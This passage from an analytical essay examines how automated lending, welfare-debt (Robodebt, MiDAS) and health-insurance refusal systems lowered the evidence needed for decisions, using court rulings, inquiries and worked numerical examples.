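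Falling house prices explain some of the failure, but probably not all of it. The main national index didn't drop below its level of two years earlier until August 2007, too late to affect the two-year default rate on loans made in 2004. When Rajan and colleagues accounted for house prices and refitted the model each year with newer loans, about half the error remained. The same kind of model, fitted to even earlier loans, had predicted defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000 with almost no average error.

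Models can also fail without any change in who bears the loss. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) tested standard statistical models and a machine-learning model on mortgages made between 2004 and 2016. Both kinds often predicted badly for loans from years other than those they were trained on, even after 2008, when private securitisation had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock attribute this to changes in how the facts on an application relate to what happens to borrowers later, such as losing a job or a fall in the value of their home. Training on loans from both good and bad times generally made the standard models more stable but did little for the machine-learning model.

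Securitisation is therefore only one possible cause of such failures, and Rajan and colleagues inferred the loss of soft information from prices and defaults without observing what loan officers did. But the problem in the example could affect any institution that trains software on cases its staff had already filtered and then removes the staff. A lender that sells its loans may have little reason to look for defaults that it would at least see in its own accounts if it kept them.

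### Emergency loans with a full guarantee

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government lent small businesses about $793 billion through the Paycheck Protection Program. Private lenders chose which applicants to serve and processed the loans, but the government bore the losses. It also paid the lenders fees, which CFO Dive puts at $36.2 billion. A lender that used software to keep its costs down could make money on almost any application it approved, even one from a fake business.

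*Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* (Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan, 2023) searched the loan records for signs of false applications: unregistered businesses, several businesses at one home address, implausibly high pay per employee, and job numbers that conflicted with what the business had told another government programme. The suspicious loans were concentrated among certain online lenders, or "fintechs". According to Banking Dive, nine of the ten lenders with the highest rates of suspicious loans were fintechs.

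The share of fintech loans with at least one warning sign rose from about 10% early in the programme to more than 40% by the end, according to a 2021 draft of the research cited in American Banker's *Fintechs found to be much likelier to OK suspicious PPP loans*. By April 2021 fintechs were making over 70% of the programme's loans. The draft counted about 1.8 million questionable loans from all lenders, worth $76 billion, or nearly a tenth of the programme's money.

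A warning sign doesn't prove fraud, since two honest businesses can share a home address. McCombs School of Business' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes* describes a letter in which some fintechs attacked the data and methods and insisted that the researchers' university stop the study's release. But the published version of the study checks the four main measures against seven others, which makes it less likely that a flaw in one main measure produced the pattern.

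The guarantee can't explain the differences between lenders, because banks had it too. Automation can't fully explain them either, because the suspicious loans were concentrated in only some fintechs. Banks often already knew the businesses that applied to them, while people with false applications had reason to seek out the lender that checked least. These differences in applicants make a careless lender's record look worse than its software alone would have, but a stricter lender would have rejected more of the false applications.

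In May 2021 a House of Representatives subcommittee began investigating the fintechs' role. It said that fintechs and their partner banks had been linked to a disproportionate number of fraudulent loans, and asked what controls they had used. Griffin (2022) later presented the research at a congressional hearing. In a memo for the hearing, the House Small Business Committee (2022) noted that fintechs may be better than banks at making small loans to small businesses, and that this benefit had to be weighed against the risks.

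The lenders' main defence is that the government wanted the money paid out quickly. Griffin and colleagues note that the programme lacked strong verification requirements for this reason. A business that would close within weeks couldn't wait for a careful review, so the lower evidence threshold was partly deliberate. If refusing a real business does much more harm than paying a fake one, a government should accept some fraud.

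Automated lenders could work quickly and still run some checks. Software can compare an application with a state's business register in seconds, and it can flag the tenth application from the same house. Such checks might have made automated lenders stricter than a rushed bank clerk. But a lender that bore no loss and earned a fee for each loan had little financial reason to add them unless the government required them.

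### Who gained access

Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, found that automation had a considerable benefit in the same programme. Black-owned businesses got their loans mainly from automated fintechs, especially in areas with more racial hostility. Small and mid-sized banks were the least likely to lend to them.

Traditional banks that automated their loan processing during the programme lent more to Black-owned businesses afterwards. This is better evidence than the fintech pattern alone, which might mean only that fintechs accepted weaker applications. Howell and colleagues found that differences in fraud rates couldn't fully explain the racial gaps, and neither could differences in how businesses applied, how well they performed or whether they already had a bank.

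They suggest that automation made small loans worth processing, let banks serve a wider area and removed human bias from decisions. None of these changes requires the bank to accept weaker applications. If a loan officer had been rejecting sound businesses because of the owner's race, approving them corrects an error without lowering the evidence threshold.

These results are compatible with those of Griffin and colleagues. Removing human review can let in both honest businesses that banks had neglected and people who made up a business. Checking applicants against a business register would stop many of the made-up businesses without bringing back the loan officer's prejudices, though it could also exclude real businesses that are unregistered.

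### Excusing mortgage lenders from buybacks

A lender that sells a mortgage to Fannie Mae promises, among other things, that it followed the underwriting rules. These promises are called representations and warranties. If one is false, Fannie Mae can make the lender buy the loan back, so a lender that sells a badly checked loan may still have to pay for it. Private investors rely on similar promises. In 2011 Bank of America agreed to pay $8.5 billion to settle claims that it had broken such promises on loans made by Countrywide, which it had bought.

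Fannie Mae relaxed part of this system in November 2025, in the same update that removed its minimum credit score. If the lender has met certain conditions, Fannie Mae will no longer enforce the promises over certain non-mortgage debts that the borrower failed to disclose and that are discovered after closing (Orrick, *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score*, 2025).

Suppose a household earns $5,000 a month and reports $2,000 in monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage, but hides a $400 car payment. The file shows a debt-to-income ratio of 40%, but the true ratio is 48%. Previously, if the household defaulted and Fannie Mae discovered the car loan, Fannie Mae could try to make the lender buy back the mortgage. Where the new relief applies, Fannie Mae bears the loss.

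The lender then has less reason to search for hidden debts. It also has less reason to refuse sound applicants for fear of a penalty, which may partly explain why lending grew after the Federal Housing Administration's 2016 change. Even when default rates for these loans are available, the effect of the relief will be hard to separate from that of removing the minimum score, because the two changes took effect within days of each other.

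Fannie Mae has a stronger motive to screen loans well than lenders in the Paycheck Protection Program had, because it bears the losses on its own bad loans. It also sets the conditions a lender must meet to qualify for relief. If those conditions reliably catch hidden debts, it matters less whether lenders would have looked for them on their own. If they don't, a loan officer might still notice the car payment, but the lender no longer loses anything if the officer misses it.

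## What happened when benefit agencies automated debt and fraud findings?

When a benefit agency wrongly demands money, most of the loss falls on the person who gets the letter. Losses from a bad loan fall on the lender, an investor or the government, all of which keep accounts and can go to court. Australia's Robodebt scheme automated demands for welfare debts from 2015 to 2019, and Michigan's MiDAS system automated findings of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. In both cases, the agency accused people on weak evidence and left them to disprove the accusation. It is harder to say how much of this came from the software and how much from the policies officials programmed into it.

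### How Robodebt turned a mismatch into a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so that someone who loses work gets help while they have no pay. The Department of Human Services relied on recipients to report those earnings and compared their reports with the annual income figures that employers gave the tax office.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, described how the department used to handle the mismatches. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces that overview. Each year staff reviewed about 20,000 files, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't explain the mismatch, the officer required employers to provide more detailed pay records. The department raised a debt, if at all, only after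 these steps.

Robodebt's planners intended to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the government later added five more years. The department wrote to each recipient, telling them to go online and explain the mismatch. If the recipient didn't reply, couldn't explain it or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the department divided the income evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. It then recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned that amount each fortnight.

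Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports earning nothing while on benefits. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year, which averages $500 a fortnight. If recipients lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar they earn above $150, she seems to have received $175 too much in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, or $2,275 in total. The department adds a 10% penalty and demands about $2,500, although she owes nothing.

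Averaging income over the year is accurate for people with steady pay, but they seldom need unemployment benefits. *Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2023) cites evidence that most recipients' earnings vary greatly over the year. The department had replaced employers' records of each payment, which were harder to obtain, with an estimate that was easy to calculate but least reliable for the people it applied to.

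### What changed together

The Royal Commission identified five differences from the earlier practice:

| | Earlier reviews | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' annual income figures | A reason to review a file | Enough to raise a debt, even if neither employer nor recipient had confirmed them |
| Finding evidence | Staff checked the file and asked employers | Recipients had to disprove the figure or face a debt and a possible 10% penalty |
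| Averaging | Limited use, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic unless the department accepted other information |
| Staff | Compliance officers handled the case | Most cases were to run entirely online |
| Years covered | One year at a time | Several years at once, going back about five years |

The department no longer limited itself to the most suspicious files, so the threshold for selection fell. It planned to handle about 289,000 cases a year, more than 14 times as many as before. The Royal Commission thought the 20,000 files that staff had already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the money owed. The additional cases were therefore weaker than the ones staff used to choose, as we would expect when an agency works down a ranked list.

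The evidence threshold also fell, because an annual figure that had previously only prompted an inquiry was now enough to settle it. The department could have opened 866,857 files and still required fortnightly pay records before demanding money.

The burden of proof also moved to the recipient. Missing payslips from employers that had gone out of business used to be the department's problem, but under Robodebt they became the recipient's. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although it had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. It deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of its letters so that people would have to respond online.

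### What silence proves

Moving the burden of proof most affected people who never replied. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. The Royal Commission concluded that, at full scale, 60% of the planned cases could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate (Self Employed Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*). The department launched the online system without properly evaluating the pilot.

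Silence is evidence of debt only if people who owe money are less likely to reply than people who don't. Suppose a department writes to 1,000 people, of whom 300 owe money, and 40% of each group reply. Of the 600 who don't reply, 180 owe money, which is 30%, the same share as among everyone who got a letter. Now suppose people who owe nothing are three times as likely to reply, so 350 of them reply and 50 of those who owe money do. The silent group then contains 250 people who owe money and 350 who don't, so a department that treated silence as proof of debt would still be wrong about most of them.

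Many people had innocent reasons for not replying. The department wrote to former recipients at old addresses, or through online accounts they no longer checked. Some people who replied still ended up with a false debt because they confirmed the annual figure was correct without knowing the department would average it.

The last stage of the trial release involved about 1,000 people. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, which equalled the number of files its staff had once reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

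### Refunds and compensation

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The Royal Commission reported slightly lower figures of $746 million in refunds and $1.751 billion in debts written off.

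A first settlement in 2021 added about $112 million in compensation. After the Royal Commission uncovered new documents, the government agreed to pay up to $475 million more, which the court approved in June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027. Most people who had repaid a false debt are due $1,750. People who claim larger losses can ask for an individual assessment instead, with payments starting in mid-2028.

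These totals don't show how many people owed nothing. For one group in the settlement, the department recalculated the debts without averaging and found that they were at least as large as the amount it had collected. The government gave up the claims because averaging couldn't support them, but some of the people involved had probably been overpaid. Still, the department had demanded the money without evidence to distinguish them from people like the woman in the example.

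### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's accusations were more serious, because fraud requires intent. A worker who misreads a form and receives an extra $300 has been overpaid but hasn't committed fraud. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched a system called MiDAS in October 2013. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes how MiDAS went from a mismatch to a fraud penalty.

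When the software found a discrepancy between a claim and an employer's wage records, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper. If they missed the deadline, the agency's rules classed them as having lied intentionally, although the program had no means of assessing intent. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same result, even if the claimant also wrote that any mistake was unintentional.

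The software then sent notices, usually after making the decision overnight. If claimants didn't appeal within 30 days, the software billed them for the overpayment, interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If they still didn't pay, the agency could take the money from their tax refunds and wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo received benefits in the first half of 2013. Her former employer later said that she had quit voluntarily, which could make her ineligible. In May 2014 a staff member opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. Cahoo said she didn't know about it. She was no longer claiming benefits and acknowledged that she had been deleting the agency's emails. A year later, because she hadn't answered, the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380.

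MiDAS also averaged income, spreading a claimant's earnings for a quarter evenly over every week in it, according to *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, an earlier ruling in her lawsuit. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then claims benefits for eight weeks without work. Averaging gives him $500 in each of the 13 weeks, so he seems to have worked and hidden his wages in all eight weeks of his claim. In Michigan, averaging could therefore make an honest claimant appear both overpaid and dishonest.

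Michigan's growth in caseload is less well documented than Australia's. The law professor Steve Gray, who ran a legal project for unemployed workers, said in Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* that the software produced far more fraud findings per case than staff had. The agency also used it to reopen cases from as far back as 2007.

### What the reviews found

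In August 2015 the agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases, and it later began re-examining the old findings. The first result was the widely reported error rate of 93%. Reviewers examined 22,427 computer-decided findings and judged that 20,965 were not fraud (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017).

The agency then reviewed cases in which staff had played some part. It reversed 47.5% of the first 14,454, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Averaged quarterly wages accounted for 72% of those reversals, or about a third of the cases reviewed. In another 15% of the reversals, reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, the agency had received relevant information after its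 decision, and in 5% there had been no overpayment.

Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final totals for people who hadn't appealed:

| Findings reviewed | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
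| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

The state also began refunding more than $20.8 million.

Nobody assigned cases to the computer or to investigators at random, so the investigators may have had a lower error rate because they received cases with stronger evidence. These figures therefore don't show that human involvement cut the error rate in half. The investigators also weren't an independent check, since staff could use the software's decision rules to make fraud findings. The rate for computer-decided cases also depended on which ones the agency reviewed. If the first 22,427 are part of the final 40,195, the agency reversed only about 74% of the rest.

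In most of the reversed cases, claimants had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. When it reviewed the cases, the agency also applied a stricter standard than it had originally, because the US Department of Labor had since rejected the use of quarterly averages to show that someone had worked while claiming. The reviews are strong evidence that the agency had accused people of fraud without proving it, but much weaker evidence that those people had been paid correctly.

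### The people who didn't appeal

The agency's defence was that claimants could appeal. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a federal appeals court noted in 2023 that the agency had sent the four remaining claimants questionnaires, notices and an explanation of how to protest before the state took any money. The court ruled that two supervisors were immune because no earlier case had clearly made such procedures illegal, but it didn't decide whether the notices were constitutional.

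Few people used these rights. Appeals settled 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, while the agency reviewed 62,784 that nobody had appealed. Michigan is unusual in having reviewed unchallenged decisions. The agency reversed about 70% of them, so failing to appeal was poor evidence that a claimant had done anything wrong.

The appeals system was also slow. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. Software had made it easy to accuse people, but each hearing still needed a judge, and workers often took a day off to attend.

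### Lost records

Some of MiDAS's mistakes may have had a technical cause. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprinted Detroit Free Press investigation from 2017, describes records that went missing or became unreadable when the agency moved them from its old computer. The software also couldn't read some of the forms claimants faxed. One judge threw out a fraud finding against a man who had accurately reported quitting his job, because his report never reached the part of the system that needed it.

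On this account, the agency's standard hadn't fallen, but the software lacked the evidence to apply it. That probably explains some cases, but it can't explain the effect of averaging, which was a deliberate rule. The rules also determined what happened when a record was missing. The agency treated a missing answer as proof, so a lost fax could lead to a fraud finding. If it had required proof of intent, the case would have stayed unresolved.

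### Savings targets and hidden legal advice

Robodebt also had causes unrelated to software. The government expected the package that included it to save $1.7 billion over five years. According to excerpts that Self Employed Australia published, the officials in charge measured success by how many reviews they completed and how much they saved. The planned reviews needed to bring in about $1,270 each to meet the $1.1 billion forecast for the scheme itself. A department that has promised such savings has little reason to look for evidence that people owe less.

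In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with legislation that required the use of actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and said that no new law was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal, and that in 2017 another had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The commission cleared four other people. The Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department resumed it after a pause.

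These explanations account well for why officials chose averaging and kept using it for years after tribunals had rejected it. They also made that choice before the online system existed. Staff had sometimes averaged incomes in earlier reviews. In the scheme's first version, which Services Australia lists as a manual process, staff handled the cases but still relied on the annual figure when a recipient didn't respond. People had therefore lowered the standard of evidence before software applied the lower standard on a large scale.

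People chose Michigan's rules too. A consulting firm, CSG, advised the agency to average earnings when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures. According to the 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the agency's policy chief said that he had advised against the fraud rules and that nobody had listened.

Money may have mattered in Michigan as well. In the earlier model, if processing is free, an institution that bears only a tenth of the loss from its mistakes acts once it is 23% sure. If it can also collect a penalty of four times the overpayment, its gain from a correct finding rises from 100 to 500, and its threshold falls to 30/530, or about 6%. If innocent people also pay without appealing, the agency profits from its mistakes and has no financial reason to hold back. The fund that received Michigan's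 penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*, and legislators used $10 million of it to help balance the budget. This doesn't prove officials wanted the revenue, but it means false findings weren't an obvious cost to them.

Australia's scheme was meant to save money, but it eventually cost the government about $3 billion net, according to Clarke and colleagues. Most of that cost came after the scheme had ended, too late to make officials more careful.

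### What the software added

A policy change alone could have lowered the evidence threshold, but the department needed automation to reach so many people so quickly. At 20,000 files a year, its staff would have needed 43 years to review 866,857 cases, while the online system, at 20,000 letters a week, could contact that many people in 43 weeks. Automation accounts for only part of this difference, because staff could have worked faster if they had stopped calling employers and averaged incomes by hand. But the department would still have had to hire and pay them, and the Royal Commission considered the removal of staff critical to the predicted savings. Without automation, the department's proposal to Cabinet would have been much less attractive.

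Averaging and automation also depended on each other. Averaging made the cases simple enough to automate, because software can divide an income figure by 26 but can't easily question a former employer who has lost the payroll records. Automation in turn made it profitable to apply averaging to everyone.

Automation also removed people who might have objected. CSG had told the Michigan agency to reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought the penalties too harsh. These employees in effect required stronger evidence than their managers wanted. The software applied the new rule from its first day. CSG had advised that an examiner review each of the software's recommendations, but also that a manager approve any decision to depart from one, which would have made disagreement harder.

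Robodebt's software was similarly inflexible. The Royal Commission found that it had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. An officer might have noticed that a recipient's payslips were already on file. But managers could also stop staff from using that kind of judgment. A whistleblower said staff weren't allowed to check the system's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided.

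Both systems worked so fast that mistakes accumulated before anyone corrected them. Michigan judges were throwing out MiDAS findings by the spring of 2014, but the software kept issuing them until August 2015. The agency's director switched off automatic fraud decisions because her staff told her the system was finding fraud too often.

### Using software only to choose cases

In the system that Robodebt replaced, computers matched income records, but a mismatch led only to a review by staff. Welfare advocates didn't object to the matching itself. Economic Justice Australia, a group of welfare-rights organisations, said that matching should be only "a starting point which triggers further investigation" (quoted in a Senate committee report reproduced in barnoldlaw, 2022).

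Michigan offers a similar contrast. The agency kept MiDAS after August 2015 but required trained staff to investigate and decide every fraud case, contacting the claimant or employer if they needed more information. In both arrangements, software could select cases on weaker evidence without lowering the standard of evidence for a finding.

Neither comparison is a controlled test, because the rules for judging evidence changed along with the role of the software. Michigan had stopped accepting quarterly averages, which alone would have prevented many false findings. Requiring staff to decide also again limits how many cases an agency can handle, so it will never contact some people who were overpaid. Robodebt and MiDAS are well documented because they failed so badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often automating benefit decisions leads to such failures.

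These contrasts also don't show whether an agency could safely automate the final decision. Much of the trouble came from using annual or quarterly totals to estimate pay for particular fortnights or weeks. If employers reported pay for each of those periods, software wouldn't need to average and could calculate many overpayments accurately, though it still couldn't tell from a wage record whether someone had lied.

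## What happened when health insurers automated refusals of care?

American health insurers review care at two points. In claim review, the insurer decides whether to pay after the patient has had the treatment, so a refusal leaves the patient with a bill. Under prior authorisation, the doctor has to get the insurer's approval before treatment. If the insurer refuses, the patient can appeal, pay for the care or go without it.

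In many states, a doctor employed by the insurer must review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Regulators expect this doctor, called a medical director, to examine the patient's records, check the insurer's coverage policy and use clinical judgment. Former executives of the insurer Cigna told ProPublica that a nurse usually screened each claim first and that processing a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars. An insurer could therefore save money by paying for a $200 blood test, even if it doubted the test was needed. The cost of review protected patients with small claims, whether or not their care was necessary.

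Prior authorisation was also rare at first. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), only 14% of employee health plans required it for hospital admissions in 1983, and insurers refused an estimated 1% to 2% of requests later that decade. Computers made it practical to review individual cases on a large scale. Medicare Advantage is the privately run alternative to the government's Medicare programme for older people. In 2022, its insurers received more than 46 million requests and refused about 7.4% of them, fully or in part. The government pays these insurers a set amount per member, so they have a financial reason to refuse expensive care.

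### Cigna's batch refusals

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna used a system called PXDX to refuse small claims without the expense of reviewing them. PXDX checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which Cigna considered the test or procedure acceptable. If it wasn't, the system marked the claim for refusal, and a medical director signed off on a batch of such claims without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off on a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

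Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes per claim, the same refusals would have taken 50,000 hours, the work of roughly 150 full-time doctors over the two months.

In 2014 Cigna was paying for every claim for one type of nerve test without review. It added the test to its PXDX list after its staff estimated that doing so would produce more than 17,800 new refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Processing a refusal by hand cost more than that, so these refusals made financial sense only if nobody reviewed them properly.

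Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the team that developed the system, said it identified claims that Cigna already had a right to refuse. He argued that reviewing each one by hand would make medicine more expensive and that everyone gains when insurers don't pay for unnecessary care. The old practice of paying every small claim wasn't careful either, and some of the 17,800 tests may have been useless. But a mismatch between two codes is weak evidence about a particular patient, and two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked basic information about the patient. Cigna was requiring less evidence to refuse these claims than it had before, even if many of the refusals were correct.

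Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. It also disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. ProPublica couldn't establish how many claims the system approved, so the share it refused is unknown.

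Review by a doctor didn't always correct a mistake. Cigna refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's $350 vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed that he was deficient. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

### Care after a hospital stay

The Senate inquiry covered decisions about much more expensive care. Its Democratic staff examined more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together insured nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. They focused on three kinds of care after a hospital stay: skilled nursing facilities, rehabilitation hospitals for patients who need intensive therapy, and long-term hospitals for people who remain critically ill. In traditional Medicare, a stay in a skilled nursing facility cost about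 $14,650 on average in 2022, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of home visits.

UnitedHealthcare initially refused 8.7% of requests for these three kinds of care in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for all prior authorisation requests barely moved, from 7.3% to 7.6%, so the overall figure that it had to report concealed the change. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained separate rates for each kind of facility, from which we can calculate combined rates for the other two insurers:

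| Requests refused, 2019 and 2022 | UnitedHealthcare | Humana | CVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% → 12.6% | 7.1% → 6.3% | 18.8% → 19.7% |
| Rehabilitation hospitals | 43.6% → 71.4% | 55.4% → 51.3% | 39.3% → 48.1% |
| Long-term hospitals | 53.7% → 83.7% | 57.3% → 61.4% | 61.7% → 72.5% |
| All three combined | 8.7% → 22.7% | 20.7% → 24.6% | 24.1% → 25.9% |

Humana's combined refusal rate rose even though it refused a smaller share of requests for both nursing facilities and rehabilitation hospitals. It received fewer requests for nursing facilities, which it usually approved, and more for the other two types of facility, which it often refused. If the mix of requests had stayed as it was in 2019, Humana's combined rate would have fallen to 19.5%. UnitedHealthcare's would still have reached 22.6%, almost the same as its actual rate.

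All three insurers objected to the report. A UnitedHealthcare spokesperson told Politico (2024) that the report ignored government criteria "demanding greater scrutiny around post-acute care". Humana called it partisan and full of errors, and CVS said that many of the documents were outdated or were drafts that didn't reflect final decisions. CVS and UnitedHealthcare also told The Lund Report that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, already audits them.

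### Did the software cause the increase?

UnitedHealthcare was introducing several tools while its refusals rose. The best known, nH Predict, was made by naviHealth and uses the records of similar patients to estimate how much care a patient will need. UnitedHealthcare's parent company bought naviHealth in 2020, and 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed this care for UnitedHealthcare.

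However, nH Predict can't directly explain the whole increase. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), evidence in a lawsuit over the tool indicates that the company doesn't use it for rehabilitation or long-term hospitals. Refusal rates for these hospitals rose by about 28 and 30 percentage points respectively, and together they account for about 40% of the additional refusals between 2019 and 2022. UnitedHealthcare also told the Senate staff that the tool didn't decide admissions to nursing facilities, though a 2022 naviHealth presentation describes staff using it "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement".

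A second tool is more directly linked to refusals. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to staff. According to minutes of a company meeting, handling became faster and refusals rose. The company attributed the rise to evidence against approval that reviewers had previously missed. If that is right, reviewers were applying the same evidence threshold with better information. But this is the company's own explanation, and the minutes don't mention any check for missed evidence in the patient's favour.

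People can increase refusals without new software. Humana's refusal rate for long-term hospitals rose from 39.9% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2022. In late 2021, more than 100 of its reviewers attended training sessions that stressed how expensive these hospitals were and how to explain a refusal. Senate staff found no evidence that predictive software caused the rise. Part of the rise was a return to normal, because the rate had been 57.3% in 2019 and Humana relaxed its requirements during the pandemic.

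The requests may also have changed. UnitedHealthcare received 35% more requests for rehabilitation hospitals in 2022 than in 2019. If hospitals had begun requesting intensive therapy for patients who needed it less, the refusal rate would have risen even if the standard had stayed the same. But the Senate staff found no sign that members had become healthier, and the main change in the government's admission criteria was a temporary loosening during the pandemic, which should have reduced refusals. The mix of patients alone therefore doesn't easily explain the ninefold rise in the refusal rate for nursing facilities.

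UnitedHealthcare very probably became stricter, but the evidence that software caused the change is much weaker. It's also unclear whether the old standard was the right one. Even after its refusal rate rose, UnitedHealthcare refused a smaller share of nursing-facility requests than CVS did. Its refusal rate for rehabilitation hospitals was far above those of both rivals, so that rate is harder to defend by comparison.

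More recent figures show large differences between insurers. A 2026 letter in *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, published by Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, cites new findings by the health department's inspector general. Humana refused 72% of requests for rehabilitation hospitals, while 16 smaller insurers refused an average of 41%. Humana's refusal rate for nursing facilities was 13.5%, more than double the 2022 figure. The inspector general couldn't say why some insurers refused so much more than others.

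### Approving requests automatically

Insurers told the Senate staff that their automated systems could only approve requests, and that a person made every final refusal on medical grounds. Automatic approval means patients don't have to wait and doctors have less paperwork. CVS projected that by the end of 2022 it would automatically approve about 76% of Medicare Advantage requests for surgery and other procedures, but only 11% of those concerning facility admissions and lengths of stay.

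The difference had a financial reason. CVS estimated in 2022 that automatically approving up to 174,000 hospital and facility admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff time, or about $76 each. Its 225,000 refusals of such admissions had saved $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each. One wrong approval could therefore cancel the savings from well over a hundred automatic approvals.

CVS had already tested this trade-off in 2019 with a model that predicted which admissions its staff would approve. When CVS set the model to approve as many as possible, 2.1% of requests were "mistakes", meaning automatic approvals that staff would have refused, and the company lost more than $400,000 overall. A more cautious setting reduced mistakes to 1.5% and saved about $3.6 million. Mistakes were about ten times as common for care after a hospital stay as for ordinary hospital admissions, so the staff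 suggested automatically approving only 2% of those requests. CVS first used the model in 2023, only for nursing facilities.

A system that can only approve requests can still lead to more refusals, because it gives staff more time to review the requests they might refuse. In 2019 CVS expected 16% more requests for procedures from the division that included Medicare Advantage, and planned to have 9% fewer people reviewing them. One of its automation projects was meant to let staff "focus on codes that have a 'significant' probability to be denied". This could be a sensible way to spend less time on obvious approvals, but it also lets an insurer require approval for more kinds of care. Between 2019 and 2022 the number of requests CVS reviewed for the three kinds of facility grew by 57.5%, while its membership grew by about 40%. Its refusals of that care rose by about 70%, although its refusal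 rate hardly changed.

### What a successful appeal proves

In 2022, Medicare Advantage patients appealed fewer than 10% of refusals, and insurers reversed more than 80% of those appealed. Patients who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, so the second figure doesn't show that four out of five refusals were wrong, though critics often cite it as if it did.

The inspector general avoided this problem by examining a sample of refused requests from 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. About 13% met Medicare's coverage rules and should have been approved. Both figures can be true. Suppose an insurer refuses 100 requests, 13 of them wrongly. Ten patients appeal, and the eight who were wrongly refused win. The reversal rate is 80%, but only five of the other 90 refusals, or about 6%, were wrong.

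Reversals can happen for reasons other than an obvious mistake. A doctor may send in records that were missing from the original request. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suggests that insurers may also give way on cases they fear losing, because a refusal they uphold goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower their public quality rating.

If the sample was typical, Medicare Advantage insurers wrongly refused about 85,000 requests in 2019. The sample also suggests that most refusals at the time followed the coverage rules, and some of the refused care may have had little value. Several studies have found that Medicare Advantage members used less care after hospital stays than people in traditional Medicare and did as well or better afterwards, for example by returning to hospital less often. Those studies mostly used data from 2018 or earlier, so they can't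 show whether the additional refusals at UnitedHealthcare were harmless.

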